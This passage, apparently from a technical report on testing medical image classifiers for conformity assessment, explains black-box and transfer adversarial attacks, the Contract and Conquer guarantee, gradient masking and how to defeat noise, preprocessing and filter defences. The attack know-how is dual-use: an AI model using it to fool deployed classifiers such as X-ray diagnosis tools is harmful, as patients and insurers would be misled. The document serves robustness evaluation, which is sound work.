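Access to ready-made models also matters. Some combinations of access have received so little research that the available attacks are weak. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to services that return only the top few scores. Their attack outperformed earlier attacks for this setting but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. A tester with such access should therefore also run a label-only attack, even though it ignores some of the available information.

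Average query counts can also mislead, because most papers average only over successful attacks. In one comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included difficult images on which SimBA had failed. On the images where these two attacks and a third, Bandits, all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

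The word "query" has more than one meaning. For transfer attacks, Zheng and colleagues use "query number budget" for the number of steps run on the substitute model, which the target's operator would not notice. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of steps, because an attacker can run a fast method for many more steps than a slow one in the same time.

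### What a test report should contain

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the test from the report and its attached files. At a minimum, these should give:

- *The system.* The terms of the access agreement, which cover the version, safeguards and output, and a description of how the system prepares images.
- *The images.* A list of identifiers, the sampling method, the accuracy before the attack, and how many images the tester excluded and why. If privacy rules prevent the release of X-rays, the tester can store them for an authorised laboratory.
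- *The attacker.* The goal (any wrong label or a particular one), the distance measure, the perturbation budget and the scale of the pixel values. A limit of 4 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *The budgets.* The maximum number of queries to the target per image, the steps on any substitute, the number of restarts, and the hardware and running time.
- *Substitutes and data.* Every other model the attacker used, how its developers trained it, and any extra images or labels. The choice of substitutes can change the success rate about tenfold, as it did for BASES on Swin-L.
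- *The software.* The code version and all settings, including defaults. For Square Attack these include the starting size of the squares and how fast they shrink.
- *Randomness.* The random seeds and the results of several runs. Djilani and colleagues ran each attack with three seeds and reported the spread.
- *Results for each image.* The label before and after, the size of the change, the query at which the attack first succeeded, and the altered image itself. Failures to find a starting image and technical faults need their own codes.
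- *Summary figures.* The success rate with its numerator and denominator, the confidence limit, and the success rate at several query budgets. Any average query count should say whether it includes failures.
- *A control run.* The result of the same code on a public, undefended model for which the success rate is already known. If the attack does much worse there than in earlier tests, the fault probably lies in the tester's set-up.

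The results for each image matter most if someone disputes the outcome. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 photographs and found that the overall success rates hardly changed, although results for individual images varied widely and for some images every attack failed. Two laboratories could therefore report the same rate while succeeding on different images, and only the results for each image would show the difference. A second laboratory can also use the stored altered images to recheck the 12 successes on the X-ray classifier with 12 queries, instead of repeating a search that took almost 400,000.

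## What a successful attack proves

Rechecking the 12 stored X-rays may confirm that the classifier mislabels them, but an altered X-ray is a valid counterexample only if the changes to it are within the allowed limits, it still shows the disease, the version on sale makes the same error, and the error matters for the product's purpose.

### Checking a counterexample

The tester should measure the pixel changes in the file that the service receives, not in the attack software. That software usually works with decimals, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the image rounds the pixel values. Rounding can undo the attack, and JPEG compression can push pixels past the limit on how much they may change. The tester should therefore save the altered image, reload it, measure the change in every pixel and send that same file to the service again.

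A counterexample that exceeds the limit even slightly is invalid, as in the verification contest that Ladner and colleagues organise. A classifier can withstand every change of four steps and fail at five, so an image with a five-step change does not refute a claim of robustness to four-step changes.

The true label is harder to check. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define it through human judgement, for attacks that have no pixel limit. Let $P_H(k\mid x)$ be the share of human annotators who give image $x$ the label $k$. The altered image $x'$ has to satisfy

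$$\arg\max_k P_H(k\mid x')=\arg\max_k P_H(k\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\ne\arg\max_k P_H(k\mid x').$$

Under this definition, an attack succeeds when people still give the altered image its original label but the model does not. The definition also assumes that the original image has exactly one correct label and that the model found it. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success by leaving an already misclassified image unchanged, or by moving the model from one valid label to another. For the X-ray test, images on which radiologists disagree should therefore be excluded before the attack starts. After the attack, a radiologist who does not know the software's output should read the altered images.

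Fazlija and colleagues add a third condition, that people should rate the altered image about as natural as an unaltered one. In their study with 346 participants, none of the six attacks they tested met it. An image can look altered and still keep its label, so this condition matters only if the claim is about changes a person would miss. The X-ray company's claim sets a pixel limit instead, so an attack within that limit counts even if the change is visible.

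To confirm the error, the tester has to run the image on the exact version under test. Ladner and colleagues found that some tools in their contest reported outputs that differed from those of the reference software. They also warn that an image very close to the decision boundary can get a different label depending on the details of the computation. An X-ray might score 0.4999 on one server and 0.5001 on another. The test plan should state how to count such cases, for example by requiring the wrong label on every machine type the company uses.

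Testers need to take more care with systems that add random noise. Croce and colleagues exclude these systems from their leaderboard, partly because the same input can get different labels on different runs. If a service returns a random wrong label for 0.3% of uploads, an attacker who sends the same unaltered X-ray 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The tester should therefore resend any image that gets a wrong label a fixed number of times and count only the labels from those repeats.

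Finally, the error has to matter. Article 15(5) concerns the whole system, so a critic's case is much stronger with evidence that the altered file gets past any filter or doctor and leads to a wrong decision.

### One image or a rate

A valid counterexample refutes the claim that the classifier is robust at one particular X-ray, but not the company's claim about how often attacks succeed. To refute the claimed rate, the tester needs enough successes in a random sample, such as 10 out of 100. If a critic finds ten successes by searching thousands of images for easy targets, they show only that the rate is above zero. A success counts against the claimed rate only if the attack stayed within the claim's limit of 1,000 queries, although one that took 5,000 queries still disproves robustness at that X-ray.

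### How Contract and Conquer works

Most black-box attacks come with no promise of finding anything. Contract and Conquer (CAC) is a transfer attack for which Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under certain assumptions, it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It attacks one image $x$ with correct label $y$ as follows:

1. *Collect answers.* Draw 10,000 images from data that the target was not trained on, and keep the 299 closest to $x$. Ask the target for its answers on these and add $x$ itself.
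2. *Train a substitute.* Train a smaller network $S_j$ to reproduce the target's answers, a method called distillation. The number $j$ counts the rounds.
3. *Attack the substitute.* Use MI-FGSM, with full access to the substitute's gradients, to find an image $z_j$ that the substitute mislabels.
4. *Check the target.* Send $z_j$ to the target. If the target gives the same wrong label, stop.
5. *Learn and contract.* Otherwise, add $z_j$ and the target's answer to the training data, shrink the search region and return to step 2.

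The search region starts as all images within $\delta$ of $x$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. After round $j$, it contains only images that are within $\delta$ of $x$ and also within

$$\rho_j=t\,\|z_j-z_{j-1}\|_\infty$$

of the latest image $z_j$. Here $z_0=x$, and $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the region shrinks. Each failed attempt also corrects the substitute at the place where it differed from the target.

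In the experiments, the attack produced ten images per round from random starting points. If it succeeded with queries left over, it restarted with a smaller $\delta$ to search for an adversarial example closer to the original.

Step 4 of the published pseudocode stops whenever the substitute and the target agree on the label of $z_j$, even if that label is correct. If the attack on the substitute fails, the program could therefore return a correctly classified image as an adversarial example. Pautov's slides for a May 2026 talk, based on joint work with Chistyakova, fix this by also requiring the shared label to be wrong.

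### The lemma and its proof

The lemma has three assumptions:

- In every round, the white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the substitute within the current region.
- No class score of any substitute changes faster than a fixed rate $\gamma$. If two images differ by at most $r$ per pixel, their scores differ by at most $\gamma r$.
- Each substitute gives the target's label on all its training images, and the score of that label leads every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$. In this lemma, $\varepsilon$ stands for confidence, not for the perturbation budget.

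Under these assumptions, CAC finds an adversarial example for the target by round $n-1$ at the latest, where $n$ is the smallest number with

$$(n-1)\ln t\le\ln\varepsilon-\ln\delta-\ln\gamma,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad t^{\,n-1}\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the steps between images shrink. Each step is at most $t$ times as long as the one before, so the distance between $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$ is at most $t^{j-1}\delta$. This bound eventually falls below $\varepsilon/\gamma$, and from then on, moving from $z_{j-1}$ to $z_j$ changes every score of the substitute $S_j$ by less than $\varepsilon$.

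At $z_{j-1}$, the substitute's top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. Between $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$, that score cannot fall by as much as $\varepsilon$, and no other score can rise by as much as $\varepsilon$, so the substitute gives both images the same label. By the first assumption, the substitute mislabels $z_j$, so this label is wrong. The substitute learned its label for $z_{j-1}$ from the target, so the target must have mislabelled $z_{j-1}$ one round earlier.

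With more than two classes, the program could fail to detect this success. The target might have classified $z_{j-1}$ as a ship while that round's substitute classified it as a dog. Both labels are wrong, but the program would continue because they differ. A tester who only wants a counterexample should stop as soon as the target gives a wrong label.

An earlier attack from an overlapping research group had a weaker guarantee. In *Model Mimic Attack*, Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) also trained a series of substitutes and assumed that each one could be attacked. They proved that the attack succeeds after a finite number of rounds, but could not calculate that number. CAC makes the calculation possible by shrinking the search region.

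### How many rounds the bound allows

Chistyakova and Pautov used $t=0.99$ and $\delta=0.125$ but give no values for $\gamma$ or $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma/\varepsilon$ is assumed to be 1,000, the lemma gives

$$n-1\ge\frac{\ln(0.125\times1000)}{-\ln0.99}\approx480\ \text{rounds}.$$

This figure is calculated from the paper's formula and does not appear in the paper. A ratio of 100 would give about 250 rounds, and a ratio of 10,000 would give about 710.

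The experiments allowed at most 500 queries per image. The stated starting set of 300 images leaves about 200, enough for 200 rounds with one image each or 20 rounds with ten. The lemma guarantees success within 200 rounds only if $\gamma/\varepsilon$ is below about 60, and within 20 rounds only if it is below about 10. The assumptions also require it to be above 8, because the substitute's scores must change at least that fast for it to be confident at $x$ and wrong somewhere within 0.125 of it.

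The slides by Chistyakova and Pautov describe the attack's 100% success rate as "guaranteed by theory". Without measured values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, nothing shows that the guarantee applied within these query limits. The success rate is better read as an experimental result, like the success rates of other attacks.

A smaller $t$ would lower the bound, to about 46 rounds at $t=0.9$ and a ratio of 1,000. But it would also shrink the region much faster, leaving less room to find an image that fools the substitute.

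### Why the guarantee presupposes a vulnerable target

Suppose the target is robust at $x$ and gives the correct label $y$ to every image in the original region. The substitute must then also give $y$ at $z_{j-1}$, with a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$. Once the search region extends less than $\varepsilon/\gamma$ from $z_{j-1}$, the calculation in the proof shows that the substitute gives $y$ everywhere in that region. The region then contains no adversarial example for the substitute, so the first assumption fails.

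If the lemma's assumptions all hold, the target already has an adversarial example and so is not robust. The lemma puts an upper limit on how long the search for that example takes, but it cannot be used to tell beforehand whether a given target is vulnerable.

The first assumption can also fail when the target is vulnerable. Suppose the X-ray classifier makes mistakes only in one small part of the original region. If the first few images lie elsewhere, the search may narrow to an area where the classifier is always right. The substitute then learns the correct label there, and the attack on it stops finding adversarial images. From outside, this looks the same as a run on a robust classifier, so a stalled run doesn't show whether the target is robust.

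Chistyakova and Pautov call this assumption "practically verifiable" and argue that a suitable substitute and training can satisfy it. A tester can check in each round whether the attack on the substitute worked, but this covers only the rounds so far, while the assumption concerns every round up to the bound. If the assumption holds that long, the target has already mislabelled an image, which the tester can see directly from the target's answers.

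Training a different substitute doesn't fully solve the problem. If a substitute has to be confidently right on an image but wrong very close to it, its scores must change steeply. Steeper scores mean a larger $\gamma$, which raises the number of rounds in the bound. The lemma requires one value of $\gamma$ for all rounds, including those for which the tester has not yet trained a substitute.

The paper names this assumption as a subject for future work. In the May 2026 slides, Chistyakova and Pautov state a revised theorem that openly assumes adversarial examples in the shrinking regions for both the substitute and the target. With $E$ as the new measure of confidence, it promises success within $\tilde k+1$ rounds, where

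$$\tilde k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(E(1-t)/(2\gamma\delta)\big)}{\ln t}\right\rceil.$$

With the same $t$ and $\delta$ and an assumed $\gamma/E$ of 1,000, this comes to about 1,000 rounds. The two bounds are not directly comparable, because $\gamma$ now limits how fast the difference between the substitute's and the target's outputs can change. A black-box tester cannot calculate that rate without access to the target's gradients, so the revised theorem is harder to apply in an assessment, although its assumptions are more explicit.

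### What the experiments found

Chistyakova and Pautov tested CAC on two types of undefended networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. Each test covered 100 randomly chosen photographs that the target network classified correctly.

CAC succeeded on all 100 photographs in all eight tests. The table gives the main results for ImageNet. The last column shows the largest change to any pixel value in each attacked photograph, averaged over those photographs.

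| Target and output | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label only | CAC | 100% | 488 | 0.153 |
| | GeoDA | 100% | 525 | 0.180 |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 500 | 0.361 |
| | Sign-OPT | 100% | 548 | 0.551 |
| ViT-B, label only | CAC | 100% | 489 | 0.165 |
| | GeoDA | 100% | 540 | 0.190 |
| | PAR | 100% | 322 | 0.889 |
| | AdvViT | 75% | 461 | 0.584 |
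| ResNet-50, scores | CAC | 100% | 490 | 0.122 |
| | Square Attack | 98% | 500 | 0.250 |
| | Sparse-RS | 94% | 500 | 0.994 |
| ViT-B, scores | CAC | 100% | 489 | 0.144 |
| | Square Attack | 26% | 500 | 0.250 |
| | Sparse-RS | 79% | 500 | 0.993 |

By this measure, CAC found the closest adversarial examples in every test. Its advantage over GeoDA was small, and on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B the two were almost equal, at 0.070 and 0.071. In straight-line distance, PAR and AdvViT found closer examples than CAC on ViT-B. Both are designed for transformers and change fewer pixels by larger amounts. CAC is also slower than some other attacks. According to the slides, it took about 17 seconds per ImageNet photograph on ResNet-50, compared with about 5 for this version of HopSkipJump.

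The success rates do not all measure the same thing. HopSkipJump's success rate is 100%, but its average change is 0.361, almost three times CAC's stated limit of 0.125. The rate evidently includes misclassified images far outside that limit, which HopSkipJump finds easily. Square Attack had to stay within a fixed limit, so its 26% success rate on ViT-B reflects a harder task than HopSkipJump's.

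For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CAC used 291 queries on average, fewer than the 300 that the starting set should have required. Either the starting set was smaller in that test or the count leaves out some queries. Which one is true matters for the X-ray company because its claim limits the attacker to 1,000 queries in total.

The choice of targets limits the results more than these details do, since success on undefended networks is weak evidence about defended ones. Djilani and colleagues also found that transfer attacks on robust targets improved by 6.49 percentage points on average when the substitutes were robust. CAC's substitutes imitate the target, so they might pick up some of its robustness. The published tests include no defended target, so they don't show whether this happens.

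### Comparing the distances with customary budgets

Croce and colleagues use budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, or about 0.016 and 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. CAC's average distances look far too large by comparison, at 0.122 to 0.165 on ImageNet and 0.050 to 0.070 on CIFAR-10.

The units in the paper are unclear. The settings limit Square Attack to a distance of 32/255, or about 0.125, but the results list its distance as 0.250 in every test. CAC's average distance of 0.153 on ResNet-50 also exceeds its limit of 0.125, which is impossible if every altered image stays within the limit. The slides give the limit as 0.250.

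The attacks may have had a larger limit than the paper states, or the software may have measured distances on a scale from −1 to 1, which would double them. The Sparse-RS results suggest the second explanation is wrong. That attack pushes a few pixels to their extreme values, so its largest change should be close to 2 on the wider scale, but the paper lists about 0.99. The next table converts CAC's averages into steps of 1/255 under both explanations.

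| Photographs | Customary budget | CAC's averages on a scale from 0 to 1 | CAC's averages on a scale from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 31–42 steps | 16–21 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 13–18 steps | 6–9 steps |

On ImageNet, the average change is at least about four times the customary budget under either reading. On CIFAR-10, it could be about equal to the budget or about twice as large, depending on the reading. Because these are averages, some of the ImageNet photographs may still have adversarial examples within four steps, but the paper does not report how many.

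Image changes of 8/255 are often visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested how well people spot altered images. Participants did poorly with small changes and much better at 8/255, where even untrained people could usually tell what had caused the model's error. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong for CIFAR-10 because simple detection programs recognised the altered images almost perfectly.

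A visible change can leave the correct label intact. For example, a person will usually recognise a dog in a photograph with every pixel 30 steps lighter or darker. For a medical product, where faint details matter, changes as large as those in the ImageNet tests would raise doubts about whether the original label was still correct, as well as about the perturbation budget.

### What such a result could show a regulator

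Suppose a market surveillance authority runs CAC on 100 randomly chosen X-rays that the company's product classifies correctly, with a limit of 4/255 and at most 500 queries per image. If it obtains ten altered X-rays that pass all the checks, it has refuted the company's 5% claim at 95% confidence. The evidence consists of the ten files, the record of how the authority chose the sample, and the query log. The company can verify the files by uploading them, and the result doesn't depend on the lemma.

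If CAC instead succeeded on all 100 X-rays with changes of about 30 steps, the result would show that the product fails under larger changes, but it would not contradict the company's claim about changes of up to four steps. The failure could still matter if an attacker can realistically make such changes without altering the correct diagnosis, but the authority would have to argue that the company set its limit too low.

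The company could also object that the attack requires data a real attacker may lack. CAC starts by choosing from 10,000 images outside the target's training data. Such images are easy to find for a photograph classifier, but someone who wants to support a false insurance claim probably doesn't have 10,000 chest X-rays. The objection is relevant if the company has stated a success rate for attackers without such data, but a counterexample still disproves a claim that the classifier is robust at a particular X-ray, whatever data the attacker used.

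Refuting the company's claim is not enough to prove a breach of the AI Act. The authority also needs to show why the failures are unacceptable for a product that sorts chest X-rays.

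## What a failed attack proves

If the authority's attack had fooled the classifier on none of the 100 X-rays, the company would probably present this as evidence of robustness. But the same result could have any of these causes:

- The classifier is robust at those X-rays, within the limit of 4/255.
- The attack is too weak to find adversarial examples that exist.
- The attack could find them, but not with 500 queries per image.
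- The tester's software has a fault. For example, it may save each altered image in a format that rounds the changes away.
- A defence hides the signal that the attack uses to choose its next step.

### Gradient masking

Defences that hide the signal an attack relies on first became a problem in white-box tests. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes gradient masking as a defence that makes the gradient uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by attacking a substitute model instead.

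Masking can also happen by accident. A classifier gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts these scores into probabilities $p_k$. PGD, the gradient attack named in the ISO/IEC draft, usually tries to increase the loss $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla L=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,(\nabla z_k-\nabla z_y).$$

If the correct class's raw score is 110 higher than every other class's, all the other probabilities are below $10^{-47}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing every raw score by 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes the probabilities large enough for the attack to work.

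*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, reports this test on a published CIFAR-10 network. Before the rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. The paper also proposes a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

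Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack in AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Network D is the one from the rescaling test. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and FAB is a gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful change. Square Attack used up to 5,000 queries per image.

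| Network | Clean | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| B | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| C | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| D | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
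| E | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |

Square Attack compares scores and needs no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking. On network A, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same effect on a handwritten-digit classifier. At one perturbation budget, PGD with 100 restarts left accuracy at 36.0%, and a single run of Square Attack left it at 2.4%.

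Black-box access alone does not explain that success. SignHunter, another black-box attack, reduced accuracy on the same digits only to 94.9% because it tried only changes of equal size in every pixel. On network C, Square Attack itself reduced accuracy only to 71.43%, while the four attacks together reduced it to almost zero.

Several attacks can agree and still overestimate a network's robustness. Square Attack, APGD with the usual loss and the developers' own tests all gave Network B an accuracy between 66% and 70%, but its true robust accuracy is at most 26.93%.

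### Defences that hide the signal from black-box attacks

Black-box attacks also need a signal, which a service can hide by rounding its scores or adding noise to them. Rounding hinders score-based attacks such as Square Attack, but not attacks that use only labels.

Noise makes a score-based attack slower. Suppose a new square lowers the "suspicious" score by $\Delta=0.002$, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.01$ to each answer. The attacker can send each image $n$ times and compare the averages. The difference between two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so for the improvement to be twice that error, the attacker needs

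$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=200.$$

A budget of 1,000 queries would then cover only five images, including the starting one. An attack with that budget would almost certainly fail, whether or not the classifier was robust.

Ordinary image preprocessing, such as resizing or cropping, can have a similar effect. Djilani and colleagues cite research in which it made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker did not account for it. Attacks designed for the preprocessing easily overcame this protection. They also cite a finding that random changes inside the network protect better against query attacks than random changes to the input.

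The protection from noisy scores can still count towards the company's claim if every customer's scores are equally noisy. But in a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image without using the target's scores, so the company cannot rely on the noise alone.

### How published defences fell

An adaptive attack is designed to break the particular defence under test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks in 2018 to break seven defences published at a single conference. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. Many of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but those attacks were too weak.

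The AutoAttack paper applied the same four attacks, with the same settings, to 49 networks from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

Later work has found the same problem in newer defences. In diffusion purification, a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it, which is supposed to erase the attacker's changes too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that this defence collapses once the tester calculates the gradients correctly and samples enough random runs. Taking a majority vote over several runs did not prevent this. In the same year, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Talluri also cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than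 AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised defence without adversarial training. The evaluation used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random runs. Talluri recommends protocols with at least 50 runs for randomised defences. The figure may hold up, but many earlier randomised defences looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully, so basing a conformity decision on it now would be risky.

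### How much black-box attacks miss

RobustBench is the best public record of how well strong attacks work against strong defences. On Croce and colleagues' current list, the top CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The top ImageNet network's accuracy falls from 78.62% to 59.68% under attack at 4/255. The attack success rates are therefore 21% and 24%, so no network on either list would meet the X-ray company's 5% pass mark against a white-box attacker.

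The ranking of the most robust networks depends on who attacked them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different CIFAR-10 network first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues rank what appears to be the same network second, with 73.10%. Their figure may be lower because they accept adaptive evaluations from outsiders and aim to show the best known estimate.

Against black-box attackers, the same kind of network looks much safer. Djilani and colleagues ran Square Attack, with up to 1,000 queries per image, and AutoAttack on the same ImageNet networks at 4/255:

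| Defended network | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack as a share of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.58% | 50.53% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.05% | 43.84% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50 | 15.09% | 42.87% | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 8.90% | 28.01% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 8.71% | 27.14% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 8.56% | 25.95% | 33% |
| Swin-L | 8.65% | 25.98% | 33% |

An assessor who has only a black-box result can't use this ratio to calculate what a white-box attack would have found, because the ratio varies widely between networks. Square Attack accounted for 24% of the accuracy that AutoAttack removed on network C above, and for 97% on network A. *Mind the box* (2021) lists results for attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes, written $\ell_1$. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on eight of the paper's nine CIFAR-10 networks and the strongest on the other.

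### AttackBench and faulty attack software

Sometimes an attack is weak because of its software, not its method. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the original developers. It ran them against nine networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, including one undefended network for each dataset. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

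They score each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy left by attack $a$ at perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and let $\rho_0$ be the clean accuracy. For each image, the combined attack $*$ takes the smallest successful change found by any of the tested attacks. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which this combination reduces accuracy to zero. The optimality score on one network is then

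$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero at 10 steps, so $\rho_0\varepsilon_0=9$. If the area under the accuracy curve is 3 for the combined attack and 4.5 for attack $a$, then $a$ scores $(9-4.5)/(9-3)=75\%$. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks.

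On CIFAR-10, with changes measured in $\ell_1$ distance, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version started the search from five random points by default instead of one, and these restarts used up the passes before the attack could look for smaller changes.

An attack's original code can perform worse than a later implementation. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default. A test plan that specifies only "APGD" therefore leaves both the implementation and the loss function open. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns against using such software without thorough validation, especially for regulatory purposes.

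AttackBench ranks only gradient-based attacks, and Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free ones to future work. There seems to be no full equivalent for black-box attacks. BlackboxBench compares different methods, but not different libraries' implementations of the same method. Someone could adapt AttackBench's optimality score by limiting queries instead of passes and running, for example, every public version of Square Attack. Until then, each laboratory has to validate its own black-box software.

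### Checks before accepting a low success rate

An assessor should start by running the same attack code with the same settings on a classifier known to be weak, such as an undefended network trained on similar X-rays. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the X-ray product is uninformative. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, SignFlip was one of the weakest attacks even against an undefended ResNet-50, so its low success rate on the defended version is weak evidence of robustness. The assessor needs further checks, because LGV would pass this one easily but broke far fewer images than Square Attack on the defended network.

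The next step is to raise the perturbation budget. An image altered by at most 4/255 also satisfies a limit of 8/255, so the success rate should rise with the budget. With no limit, the attacker could replace the X-ray with a different one, so the rate should approach 100%. In AttackBench, one implementation of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images with unlimited $\ell_1$ changes, which suggests a fault or unsuitable settings. But the weak ART version of APGD reached 98.8%, so passing this check does not show that an attack finds small changes well.

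A plateau in success rate at larger budgets can also be a sign of a weak attack. AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of the images at 4/255 against the defended ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues tested. Those altered images remain valid at 16/255, yet none of the nine transfer attacks in their tests exceeded 19% at that budget, even with five times the usual number of steps. The low plateau therefore came from the attacks, which used a substitute without adversarial training, although Djilani and colleagues read such results as a sign that the network's robustness holds up.

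The assessor should also raise the query budget. In the invented X-ray test, Square Attack's success rate was still rising at 10,000 queries, so its low rate at 1,000 cannot support a broader claim that the classifier is robust.

After that, the assessor should try several families of attack: score-based, label-only and transfer from substitute models. An X-ray counts as broken if any of them succeeds. This guards against relying on one ineffective attack, such as FAB on network A, which failed completely when the others did not. An assessor with white-box access should also run a gradient attack to check how much the black-box attacks missed.

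Finally, the tester has to study the defence and try to get round it. If the service adds noise, the tester can average repeated answers. If it shrinks images before classifying them, the tester can search for changes that survive the shrinking. If it uses a filter, the tester needs an attack that avoids it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that other attacks did better than AutoAttack once a simple detector was in place.

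A tester can adapt a transfer attack by choosing a different substitute model. When Djilani and colleagues switched from an ordinary substitute to an adversarially trained one, the GHOST attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against an undefended ResNet-50, however, adversarially trained substitutes lowered attack success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. The tester therefore has to try both kinds of substitute or find out which defence the target uses.

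A notified body is in a good position to design an adaptive attack, because it receives the technical documentation, including the description of the defence, before it tests. It can still run the attack through the ordinary interface.

Adaptive evaluations have no natural stopping point. Croce and colleagues note that these evaluations take a lot of time and are, by definition, not standardised. For this reason, RobustBench generally accepts only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the classifier. A commercial product with noise and filters would not qualify, so its assessor can't substitute AutoAttack for an adaptive attack. The assessor's report should state who attacked the product, how long they spent and what they tried.

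AI agents may reduce the cost of attacking a defence. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues that tested whether agents could break defences on their own. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them, but only 13% of defences in real research code. Another model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what an assessor could now achieve with one.

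### The claim that remains

Suppose the X-ray test passes all these checks. The assessor could then write:

> Three families of attack and ten working days of adaptive attempts succeeded on 12 of 400 randomly chosen X-rays. The attacks were limited to 1,000 queries per image in total and changes of at most 4/255. The 95% upper limit on the success rate for this set of attacks is 4.8%.

This result makes it unlikely that an outsider with similar skill, tools and access could fool this version of the product on more than 5% of correctly classified X-rays. A company could reasonably cite it to support a claim about such attackers.

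The 4.8% accounts for chance in the choice of X-rays, but not for the possibility of a better attack, such as the additional runs that later broke more images on network A. Only a proof of robustness, where one is available, rules out untried attacks.

The result also applies only to the kind of change the tester allowed. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted the worst result across all the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

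## What formal certification adds and what it costs

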